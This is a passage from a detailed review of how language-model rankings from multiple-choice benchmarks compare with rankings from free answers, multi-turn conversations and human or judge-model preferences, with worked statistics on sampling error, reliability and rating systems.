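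The evidence that conciseness is distinct is more consistent. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), the language model Llama 3 ranked summaries of program code. Its rankings on accuracy and three other content criteria correlated with the aggregate ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while its ranking on conciseness correlated at 0.40. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. In 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of about 0.8 on one factor (a loading is roughly the correlation between a score and a factor). Conciseness had a loading of −0.10 on that factor and 0.60 on a separate one for brevity.

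Style and correctness depend on the same factor, which makes it hard to treat them as separate properties. A separate KIEval score is probably most useful for conciseness.

Testing each conversational ability with different tasks is a stricter way to find out whether the abilities are distinct. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hy-MultiTurn*, using Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. They reviewed a large Chinese chatbot's failures, identified six types, and wrote about 35 new tasks for each. In a task for constraint memory, a user mentions a cat early on and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers for the home. A model fails if it suggests lilies, which are toxic to cats. Constraint synthesis requires the model to track values the user revises, such as a price that goes up and then back down. Action suppression requires it, for example, to withhold a quarantine plan until a formal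 condition for the quarantine is met.

This test scores each reply against a checklist of small requirements. Three judge models decide on each requirement separately, which is meant to prevent a halo effect. For one of the six dimensions, a program does the checking. The main score is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

Ye and colleagues then ranked 22 model configurations on each dimension and compared the rankings. The Spearman correlations range from 0.47 to 0.90, so some general competence seems to help on every dimension, but constraint synthesis correlates at only 0.47 to 0.64 with four of the others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second in constraint memory but 19th in constraint synthesis. After several price changes, it reported a price that the user had already replaced.

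Hy-MultiTurn's correlations are not directly comparable with those among KIEval's aspects. In KIEval, the same rank correlation between judged accuracy and the other aspects, averaged over benchmarks, is 1.00 for logic and coherence, 0.86 for relevance and 0.54 for conciseness. These values are inflated because the same judge scores every aspect from the same replies. Hy-MultiTurn tests each dimension on different tasks, so chance differences between two sets of 35 tasks lower its correlations. Its 22 configurations also cover only 17 different models, because five appear both with and without extended reasoning. Even so, Hy-MultiTurn's results are better evidence of distinct abilities than KIEval's, because a single judge's overall impression could hardly produce a pattern like Gemini's.

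### Few models and near-ties

If KIEval's ranking had nothing to do with accuracy, all 5,040 possible orders of the seven models would be equally likely. Only 174 of them, or 3.5%, have four or fewer inversions. The two rankings are therefore probably related, but how strongly is very uncertain. If the seven models are treated as a sample from a larger population, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for rho of about −0.1 to 0.95. With 30 models and the same rho, the interval would be about 0.47 to 0.86.

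Leaving out one model at a time gives values of rho from 0.54 to 0.94. The lowest value comes from leaving out either MPT-7B or Llama 2 7B, the two weakest models in accuracy. Each has the same rank on both measures, so including them raises the agreement without giving a buyer any information about the top models. A researcher can therefore get a high correlation by including some models that do badly on both measures.

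Scores also contain sampling error, because a benchmark is only a selection of the questions that its makers could have asked. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is 0.4 points for a model that scores 60% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, and 1.3 points for one that scores 40% on the 1,350 C-Eval questions that Yu and colleagues used. For both Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, the five-benchmark average has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Their averages differ by 0.1 points, and if their errors are independent, any difference below about 1.2 points could plausibly be due to chance.

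The two models' KIEval scores differ by 4 points, and each score rests on up to 1,000 dialogues. If the scores of single dialogues had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a difference of about 2.2 points would be statistically significant. The results can reasonably be read as showing that the two models are equally accurate and Llama 2 13B converses better. Calling the pair an inversion would imply that the other model is more accurate.

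Remeli and Hardt deal with near-ties by including only models whose accuracies are at least one percentage point apart. This rule would exclude either Mistral 7B or Llama 2 13B from the KIEval comparison, because the two are equally accurate. The choice matters, since rho would be 0.66 without Mistral 7B and 0.83 without Llama 2 13B. Keeping both and counting them as tied avoids that choice.

### Scores near the ceiling

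Near-ties become more common as models approach the top of a scale. GPT-3.5 already scores between 97.1 and 99.3 on KIEval's five aspects for ARC-Easy. Even a much better model could gain hardly any points, so several such models would be ranked in more or less random order.

Static benchmarks have the same problem. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) collected the scores that developers report for their own models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. As of July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had 93.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 92.8%, and the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 91.2% and 90.1%. Only about seven questions separate the highest score from the lowest, and each score has a standard error of around 2 points. A conversational ranking that put the four models in the opposite order would have a tau of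 −1 with GPQA Diamond but could still be compatible with these scores.

Close scores are less of a problem on a large benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, Hakimov and colleagues list 87.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 85.2% for Qwen3.6-35B and 82.6% for Gemma-4-26B. These gaps are several times the sampling error. Differences in how the developers ran the test are a greater concern, and adding questions would not remove them.

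Judges' scores are often worse at separating strong models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judge models rate the replies of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set, for the difference to be statistically detectable. The median improvement Anand found in published papers was 0.28 points. Among ten of the strongest current models, differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets. The rest came from the questions, the judges and chance.

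### Unreliable measures

Noise has a predictable effect on a correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. A standard result from test theory links the correlation a researcher observes to the one that perfect measures would show:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √( reliability of x × reliability of y )

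Suppose multiple-choice accuracy has a reliability of 0.9 and the conversational score has a reliability of 0.7. Even if both measured the same ability, their expected correlation would be only √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.79. An observed correlation of 0.75 would be close to that maximum, so it would be little evidence that conversation requires a different ability.

The formula applies to Pearson's r and only roughly to rank correlations. It also describes an expected value, so a small sample can exceed the limit by luck. Without Yi-6B, KIEval's r of 0.92 is above the limit of 0.79, and dividing 0.92 by 0.79 gives an impossible correlation of 1.16. Either KIEval's measures were more reliable than in this example or the six models happened to line up well. This is a reason to be careful with the formula when there are few models. Another is that dividing by a guessed reliability can make almost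 any disagreement look like agreement.

Reliability is better measured than guessed, and Anand's study shows why more questions may not be enough. Judges differ in which systems they favor. If σₛ² is the variance between systems and σₛⱼ² the variance due to judges favoring different systems, the reliability of a score from one judge approaches

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

as the number of questions grows, and it cannot go higher. For MT-Bench questions this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones, because the other three included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. If the accuracy measure had a reliability of 0.95, the expected correlation with such a score would be at most 0.75 or 0.87, depending on the set of judges. Letting judges choose between two replies raised the ceiling to 0.99, so the limit belongs to this way of scoring and not to language models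 as judges in general. KIEval has one judge that scores single replies, which is the vulnerable design.

A judge's inconsistency is another source of noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an average of 13.6% of outcomes changed when the same judge repeated its work with random sampling switched on. On a 100-question test, that creates a non-trivial probability of reversing the order of two models up to ten points apart. KIEval avoids this by running without random sampling, but slightly different wording in the instructions might still have reversed close decisions.

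Aspects can also differ in reliability, which makes the table of correlations by aspect harder to interpret. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that judges rating replies in the HelpSteer-2 dataset had reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. If multiple-choice accuracy has a reliability of 0.9, its expected correlation with a coherence score of reliability 0.40 is at most 0.60. An aspect may therefore seem unrelated to knowledge only because the judge rates it inconsistently.

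Multiple-choice accuracy can be unstable too. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares how the same systems rank on the same benchmarks when tested through the programming interface that testers normally use and through the chatbot that ordinary users see. The Spearman correlation between the two accuracy rankings was 0.75 for HellaSwag, 0.32 for ARC and only 0.11 for MMLU, with an average of 0.52 over nine benchmarks. These correlations don't strictly measure reliability as the formula defines it, because a chatbot may add instructions or tools that actually change what the model does, but they are still a useful baseline. If two MMLU rankings of the same products barely correlate, a low correlation between MMLU and conversational quality needs no special explanation.

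### The same calculation on models from 2026

The numbers for a more recent comparison come from Hakimov and colleagues, who had models play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words, or negotiating how to divide up some items. Each model played with copies of itself, and a program checked the rules and the results. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games played to the end multiplied by the average quality of play. It measures performance over several turns in which each move depends on the last, but it is not a conversational quality score like KIEval's, because no judge rates logic or relevance.

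| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Rank | Dialogue games in English | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.6 | 1 | 84.4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 2 | 91.8 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.2 | 3 | 65.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.1 | 4 | 64.8 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 87.0 | 5 | 68.2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86.0 | 6 | 55.6 | 6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.3 | 7 | 50.6 | 8 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 43.9 | 8 | 54.6 | 7 |

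The squared rank differences add up to 10, so rho is 1 − 60/504 = 0.88. Four of the 28 pairs are inverted, which gives a tau of 0.71. Hakimov and colleagues report a much lower tau of 0.40 because they compare only the first five models in the table. Those five form ten pairs, three of which are inverted. Adding the three weaker models adds 18 pairs but only one more inversion. The two rankings agree well across the whole range but only moderately near the top, where most buyers would be choosing.

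Pearson's r is only 0.52, mainly because of Mistral-Large-3, which scores 38.4 points lower than Gemma-4-26B on GPQA Diamond but plays the games slightly better. This is the only inversion in the table with a large gap in accuracy, and the gap may be due to differences in testing, since the developers tested their own models under different conditions. Hakimov and colleagues caution that the scores indicate only approximate standing. In the other three inversions, the accuracies differ by at most 4.2 points, which is too little to distinguish reliably from chance with 198 questions. The game scores are also noisy because each model played the games only once in each language, with random sampling on. Finding out whether GPT-5.4 converses better than Claude Opus 4.8 despite being less knowledgeable would require testing both under the same conditions, with enough questions to establish that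 Claude Opus 4.8 is more knowledgeable.

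## What changes when answer options are removed or turns are added

KIEval changes the answer format, the number of turns and the questions at once, so its scores can't show which change made Yi-6B rank below Llama 2 7B. Other researchers have kept correctness as the criterion and changed only the answer format or the number of turns.

Most models score lower when answer options are removed or turns are added, but lower scores don't by themselves change a ranking. Two models swap places only if the leader loses more points than the follower by a margin larger than its lead. For example, a model that leads by 5 points and loses 20 stays ahead of a rival that loses 18 but falls behind one that loses 12.

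### What the options give away

Models can change order even when the answer options stay in place and only the way the tester reads the answer changes. Lyu and colleagues compared two ways of reading answers for ten models from 2023. On MMLU, Mistral 7B scored 52.8% when it wrote its answer but 38.5% when they compared the probabilities of the option letters. Llama 2 13B scored 41.7% and 44.6%, so it trails Mistral 7B by 11 points under the first method and leads by 6 under the second. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 9 are in opposite orders under the two methods. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) raises the same concern about questions on images, where the prompt's format alone can affect the ranking.

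Options also help a model that doesn't know the answer. In the tank question, "It drops to zero" looks too extreme to be true, and ruling it out raises a guesser's chance from one in four to one in three. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, to measure how much such clues help.

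| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Trained model that sees only the options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (a larger set modelled on GPQA) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make it harder to guess correctly. But a language model wrote the extra wrong options, and they seem to differ from the correct ones in ways that another model can learn. Such clues are strongest in HellaSwag, and may be part of the reason Yi-6B far outscored Llama 2 7B on that benchmark but did worse in conversation.

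These percentages measure how easily a model can learn the clues that separate right options from wrong ones, not how much an ordinary model uses them. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not use the clues at all. The clues affect a ranking only if some models use them more than others.

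Answer options can also help a model that tries to solve the problem properly. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually work out an answer first and then look for it among the options. If it isn't there, they try again or check the options one by one. This helps them catch some of their mistakes, but they can't make the same check when a user asks a question without options.

### Marking written answers against the key

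Removing the options brings back the old problem that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Chandak and colleagues propose solving this with answer matching. The candidate model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then gets the question, the candidate's answer and the correct option from the original benchmark, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than a judge model's usual task of deciding whether a reply is correct without being given the answer.

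One study tested answer matching, in which a model checks a written answer against a reference answer, on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose written answers a program can check. It measured agreement with the program by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Answer matching reached 0.97 with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters and 0.98 with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Without the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72. A multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because the model being tested picked the correct option for problems that it got wrong when it had to write the answer.

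In one variant of multiple choice, the candidate sees each option separately and judges whether it is correct. The candidate's accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the variant's agreement with the program was only 0.43. The two methods counted different sets of problems as solved.

Chandak and colleagues then compared how 17 models ranked on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro with and without answer options. Without them, accuracy on GPQA Diamond dropped by over 20%, and the best models scored 60%. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell in the GPQA Diamond ranking. Several small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Chandak and colleagues find this rise plausible because companies usually optimise such models for chat.

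Many benchmark questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following...") or have several correct answers, so the comparison uses only 126 questions from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro, which human annotators selected to avoid these problems. The selection favors science and mathematics. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4 points, so only large changes in GPQA Diamond scores are informative.

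### A large loss that left the order intact

Removing the answer options did not change the ranking of chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The study gave six commercial chatbots with web search five-option questions about BBC articles published the same day. To check how much the options helped, the researchers repeated one day's questions without them, which produced 850 pairs of answers. Three language models separately compared the written answers with the correct ones, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them.

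Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which model did the marking. The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever model marked the answers. Removing the options mostly widened the gaps between them. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost the most (22 points), while Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest, lost 13 and 11.

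Two features of the study may explain the difference from the answer-matching results. The six chatbots' scores were far apart, from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main two-week test, whereas many of the 17 models on one benchmark had similar scores. The questions also depended on finding the right article. Suzgun and colleagues trace over 70% of errors in the main test to the search step, which a chatbot has to do whether or not it is given answer options. The perfect agreement may also be partly luck, because each chatbot answered at most 150 questions in the repeat and its score without options has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

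The order also held in an experiment that kept the options but made them harder to exploit. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions into one list, from which a model has to pick the right answer to each question. On QuALITY, a reading test, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 70% to 64% as the groups grew from three questions to six. The five models tested kept the same order at every group size.

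### No average loss, but a different order

A medical test found the opposite result, with the average score hardly changing but many models changing rank. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell how urgently a person needs care. In the static, multiple-choice condition, the model read a description of the case and picked one of four levels, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department now. In the other condition, it wrote an ordinary reply to the person, and GPT-4.1 decided which level the reply conveyed. Both conditions used the same 527 cases and the same correct levels. The model wrote only one reply per case, so the comparison changes the answer format but adds no turns.

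Average accuracy was 70.6% with the four options and 71.5% in free replies, but the ranking changed. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first (85.3%) to sixth (71.9%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth (70.8%) to first (78.0%). Three models did significantly better with options, five did significantly better without them, and the differences for the other four could be due to chance. Of the 66 pairs of models, 22 switched order, although some of these were nearly tied, since the top six models in free replies were within about 6 points of each other.

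The ranking changes because models convey less urgency when they write to a person than when they pick an urgency level. When a model's two answers differed, the free reply conveyed the lower level 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had overstated the urgency of a quarter of the cases in multiple choice, so a milder tone corrected many of its errors. Claude Opus 4.7 had made few such errors, and the share of cases whose urgency it understated rose from 7% in multiple choice to 26% in free replies. In a typical failure, the reply starts by suggesting a call to the doctor and mentions the signs of an emergency only further down.

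A careful reader of such a reply might still go to hospital in time, so part of the result depends on how GPT-4.1 labels it. Linzmayer and colleagues checked this by having two of the paper's authors label 132 replies. GPT-4.1's labels matched theirs on 75% to 84% of replies, and the two authors' labels matched each other on 73%. Labelling errors add some noise to the ranking, but they would have to differ a great deal between models to make one model's score fall by 13 points and another's rise by 7.

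### Test questions in the hands of users

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) added turns by having people answer benchmark questions with a chatbot's help. They took 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Workers could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, and they earned 10 cents per correct answer on top of a fixed payment. Half had to try each question themselves before consulting the chatbot.

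The static condition used two versions of a multiple-choice test. In one, the model could answer only with a letter. In the other, it saw the question and options but could answer freely, and GPT-4o extracted its choice. The accuracy of users with a chatbot differed from the chatbot's own accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the letter-only version and 10 on the free-text version, so allowing free-text answers removed about half of the gap.

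GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in the free-text test. With users involved, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if users had first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller lead. Users often phrase a question less completely than the benchmark does, which lowers accuracy. They also catch some of the chatbot's mistakes, and Llama makes more of them. This is only one pair of models, and GPT-4o stayed ahead on average. But if users shrink other leads this much, models 5 points apart on MMLU could end up almost level, and small differences in how well they work with people could decide the order.

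Agreement was even weaker on individual questions. A chatbot's free-text accuracy on a question had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of users who asked the chatbot about that question. Chang and colleagues would have expected a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 if both sets of results came from the same distribution.

### Spreading a task over several turns

Users also rarely state a whole task at once. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, measured how this affects performance on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and calls to software tools, none of them multiple choice. In the static condition, the model gets the complete task in one message. In the conversation, a simulated user reveals it piece by piece. For example, the user asks how much a chef spent on onions, then mentions that there were 4 bags, then that each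 weighed 50 pounds, and finally that a pound cost $1.50. A program checks only the last answer.

Average accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7% in one message to 55.4% over several turns. Two questions about a detail the user had already given lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points, although they didn't change the task. Some models lost little on programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 96% to 93%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 98% to 95%. Both stayed at 85% or above even when the simulated user asked for clarification or proposed a change. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may be the reason. The same two models lost more than 50 points on database queries.

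With all tasks pooled, GPT-5.6-Luna ranked sixth of eight models on complete tasks and first over several turns, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from second to sixth. The two rankings order 8 of the 28 pairs of models differently, and each of those 8 pairs includes one of these two models. The complete tasks were too easy to separate the top six models well, since all six scored between 93% and 98%. Something besides the models' abilities may have limited scores in the conversations, since five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on database queries over several turns.

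Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then withdraw it, for example by suggesting 2 bags of onions instead of 4 and then telling the model to ignore that. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the conversation without the proposal, and 60% of the new errors contained the rejected detail. When the whole task, the proposal and its rejection were all in a single message, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. Most of this loss therefore comes from mentioning a wrong detail rather than from having multiple turns, so a static test could measure it.

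Rankings can also change with the number of turns. *UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs, in conversations with a user. Four leading agents ranked in six different orders as the turn limit rose from one to eight. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks within the first turn, and GPT-6-Astra solved the most by the eighth. At eight turns the four agents were within six points of each other, so the order changed among agents with similar scores.

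### Comparing a model with itself

A model may score low in conversation because it handles conversation badly or only because it is weak at the task. To separate these explanations, *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compares each model with itself. The model answers the same request once with no earlier turns and once at the end of a conversation on related topics, and a judge picks the better reply. The request is complete in both cases, so the model doesn't need the earlier turns to answer it. If a model handles conversation as well as single requests, the judge should pick its reply from the conversation about half the time. The judge picked that reply 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For the small open model Qwen 3 8B, the figure was 53.2%, so the earlier turns may even have helped it a little.

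This test measures a judge's preference, not correctness, and its static condition is a single open request. It is still useful here because it applies the same criterion with and without the earlier turns. Graf and colleagues also compared every model's replies with those of a fixed reference model, so the models can be ranked in each setting. Most of the ten models did clearly worse in conversation than on the single request, but the two rankings disagree on only 2 of the 45 model pairs, both near-ties.

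Unlike in a real conversation, models in this test don't have to deal with their own earlier mistakes, because the reference model wrote the previous replies. The final request also includes all the information they need. The ranking changes more when models have to find missing information themselves.

### When the model has to ask

Medical test questions usually give a complete description of the case, which doctors rarely have at the start. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence that gives the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, and order tests, whose results come from the original case. It must name a diagnosis within 50 turns. In the static condition, the model gets the complete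 written case, including all test results, and names a diagnosis without answer options. A language model grades the diagnoses, and the scores below also count partly correct ones, such as the right type of disease without the exact variant.

| Model | Complete case (%) | Rank | Own consultation (%) | Rank | GLM 5.3 Flash's consultation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 1 | 47.4 | 3 | 56.3 |
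| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 2 | 54.4 | 1 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 3 | 50.3 | 2 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 4 | 38.5 | 4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 5 | 23.6 | 6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 6 | 21.9 | 7 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 7 | 25.7 | 5 | 44.9 |

GPT-6 Luna was the best model on complete cases but came third when it had to question the patient. It went from leading GLM 5.3 Flash by 4.2 points to trailing it by 7.0, and with 1,000 cases both differences are probably real. Four of the 21 model pairs changed order between the two conditions. Two of those pairs involve Gemma 3 27B and the other weak models, whose scores are close in both conditions.

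The last column shows that the order changed because some models ask better questions than others, not because a conversation affects their reasoning in different ways. Ravenda and colleagues took the consultations that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted, removed its diagnoses and had the other six models finish them. All six improved, and the weakest three roughly doubled their scores or came close. Given the same evidence, the seven models ranked in exactly the same order as on complete cases.

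Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, found similar reversals with 10 older models and 1,000 cases from five collections. The static condition was again a complete written case with an open diagnosis, and models lost about 20 points on average when they had to ask questions instead. GPT-5 ranked first in both conditions. GPT-5-mini ranked second on complete cases, with an average of 74.9%, but when it had to ask questions it scored 40.7%, behind DeepSeek-V3.2 (46.5%) and GLM-4.6 (45.5%).

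Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with additional training on medical texts, beat the original by 2 points on complete cases but lost to it by almost 14 in consultations (12.9% against 26.5%). Long and colleagues also found that Meditron uncovered 30% of the recorded facts on average, compared with 53% for the original Llama.

Qwen2.5-7B uncovered more facts than GPT-5 but made far fewer correct diagnoses. When Long and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B ask the questions and GPT-5-mini make the diagnosis, the pair was right in 58.2% of cases. GPT-5-mini was right in 51.5% when it did both jobs under the same procedure. When GPT-5-mini asked the questions and Qwen2.5-7B made the diagnosis, accuracy was 27.1%.

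### How much reordering needs no rating of quality

The next table lists the comparisons in which both evaluations measure correctness. The counts of inverted pairs are calculated from the published scores and rankings.

| Comparison | Static condition | Change | Average change in accuracy (points) | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Multiple choice, letter probabilities | Written answer, options still visible | +3 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
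| Suzgun and colleagues | Multiple choice | No options | −16 to −17 | 0 of 15 |
| Linzmayer and colleagues | Multiple choice | Free reply | +1 | 22 of 66 (33%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete task, no options | Task spread over turns | −36 | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Ravenda and colleagues | Complete case, no options | Model must ask | −32 | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Long and colleagues | Complete case, no options | Model must ask | −20 | 6 of 45 (13%) |

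KIEval's overall score inverted 19% of pairs, which is well within this range, so a disagreement of that size can arise even if nobody rates style, brevity or any other quality. The average loss is a poor predictor of how much the order changes. The order held in the news study despite a loss of 16 points, and it changed most in AcuityBench, where the average barely moved.

The percentages depend heavily on how close the models are to each other, and they can't be added up. Three of the six comparisons start from tasks without options, so they leave out the effect of removing the options. Going from multiple choice to a conversation would combine both effects, which could reinforce each other or partly cancel out. None of these studies changed the form, the setting and the criterion one after another for the same models.

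The first step in explaining an inversion between two models is to remove the answer options from the benchmark's questions. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching costs no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider. If the two models swap places without the options, the inversion can be explained without appealing to conversational quality. If they keep their order, the next step is to test whether that order holds when the models have to ask for the information they need.

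## Accuracy rankings compared with human and machine preferences

Most comparisons in the previous section counted correct answers, but public chatbot rankings mostly use choices between two replies. Studies that compare preference ratings with accuracy report Spearman correlations from −0.30 to above 0.9. The result depends heavily on which models the researchers included, which kinds of prompts they used and what they asked the judge.

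Wei, Chen and Luo (2024) gave an early report of disagreement in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 picked the right option for 54.0% of a filtered set of MMLU questions, but scored 39.7% when it wrote its own answers and GPT-4 matched them to the options. Wei and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use, and built an alternative ranking of 24 models by having GPT-4 compare their replies to real users' questions. They also tested all 24 models on 11 multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy varied with the method of reading the answers, and every model scored lower when it had to pick the right option with the options in several different orders. But they report the drop from multiple choice to written answers for only one model, so that comparison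 doesn't show how many models would change rank.

### From votes to ratings

Leaderboards usually express the Bradley-Terry strengths from the first section in points, on a scale borrowed from chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead has an expected win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead raises that to 76%. One unit of strength on the earlier scale is about 174 points on this one.

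Suppose Alder wins 64 of 100 votes against Cedar, and Cedar wins 64 of 100 against Birch, a third invented model. Ratings that put Alder 100 points above Cedar and Cedar 100 points above Birch fit these votes exactly, and they predict that Alder would win about 76 of 100 against Birch. If Alder wins only 60 when voters compare the two directly, no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The program then computes the ratings at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which puts Alder 57 points above Cedar and Cedar 57 points above Birch. These ratings predict 58 wins for Alder over Cedar, compared with the actual 64, and 66 over Birch, compared with the actual 60.

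The formula assumes that, for any two models, only the difference in their strength matters. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption on Chatbot Arena's votes and finds that it fails for models that give similar answers.

Some rankings use Elo ratings, which have the same formula as Bradley-Terry but change after every vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Remeli and Hardt tried both methods on the same comparisons. The Bradley-Terry rankings agreed more closely with accuracy, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Elo.

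Overall preference rankings combine the votes of many users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computes a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and compares it with the overall ranking. The average Spearman correlation is 0.04 when models are ranked by Bradley-Terry and 0.43 when they are ranked by Elo. Tastes may differ that much, but part of the disagreement is probably noise, because one person's votes cover few of the possible model pairs. The large gap between the two methods on the same votes also suggests noise.

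### Four models of one family

The most favorable result for benchmarks comes from Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They studied four chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid raters compared a conversation with one of these models to a conversation with GPT-3.5, and marked on a seven-point scale which one they preferred and how strongly. The study covered 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn dialogues, and at least three raters judged each comparison. It also ran the four models on 160 benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject separately.

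Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the raters' preferences. HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU subjects such as nutrition and sociology were among the best predictors. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse with the raters in three categories: safety, prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and prompts designed to draw out dishonest replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break rules about safety and honesty more easily, or that the safety tests are not very good. Two other categories, help with language and open question answering, had no clear relation to most benchmarks.

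The four models differ in little besides size, and larger models in the same family do better at almost any task. Any two scores that rise with size will therefore correlate strongly, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

Wei and colleagues tested three of the same four models, and their scores show how strong this effect is. The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions ranked in order of size on MMLU, HellaSwag, yes-or-no reading questions and questions about social situations. The Pearson correlation between their MMLU and HellaSwag scores is 0.999. The order is no longer the same across benchmarks when another model family is included. The largest model of the first Llama generation beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by 6 points on MMLU but trailed it by 17 on HellaSwag,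 although the method of reading answers was the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations between the 160 benchmarks and 55 human scores. They read these as a general ability plus some subtler patterns, but random scores for four models would also have given three dimensions. Once the average of four scores is fixed, only three of them are free to vary, so data from four models can never have more than three dimensions.

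Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human scores from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but a formula that captured only the effect of model size could have done as well. They warn that the small sample may limit how far the result generalizes. The same caution applies to the negative correlations for safety. If raters liked the larger models less on safety prompts, nearly every benchmark would correlate negatively with safety, so 160 negative correlations would amount to little more than one observation about size.

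### When the judge looks for the correct answer

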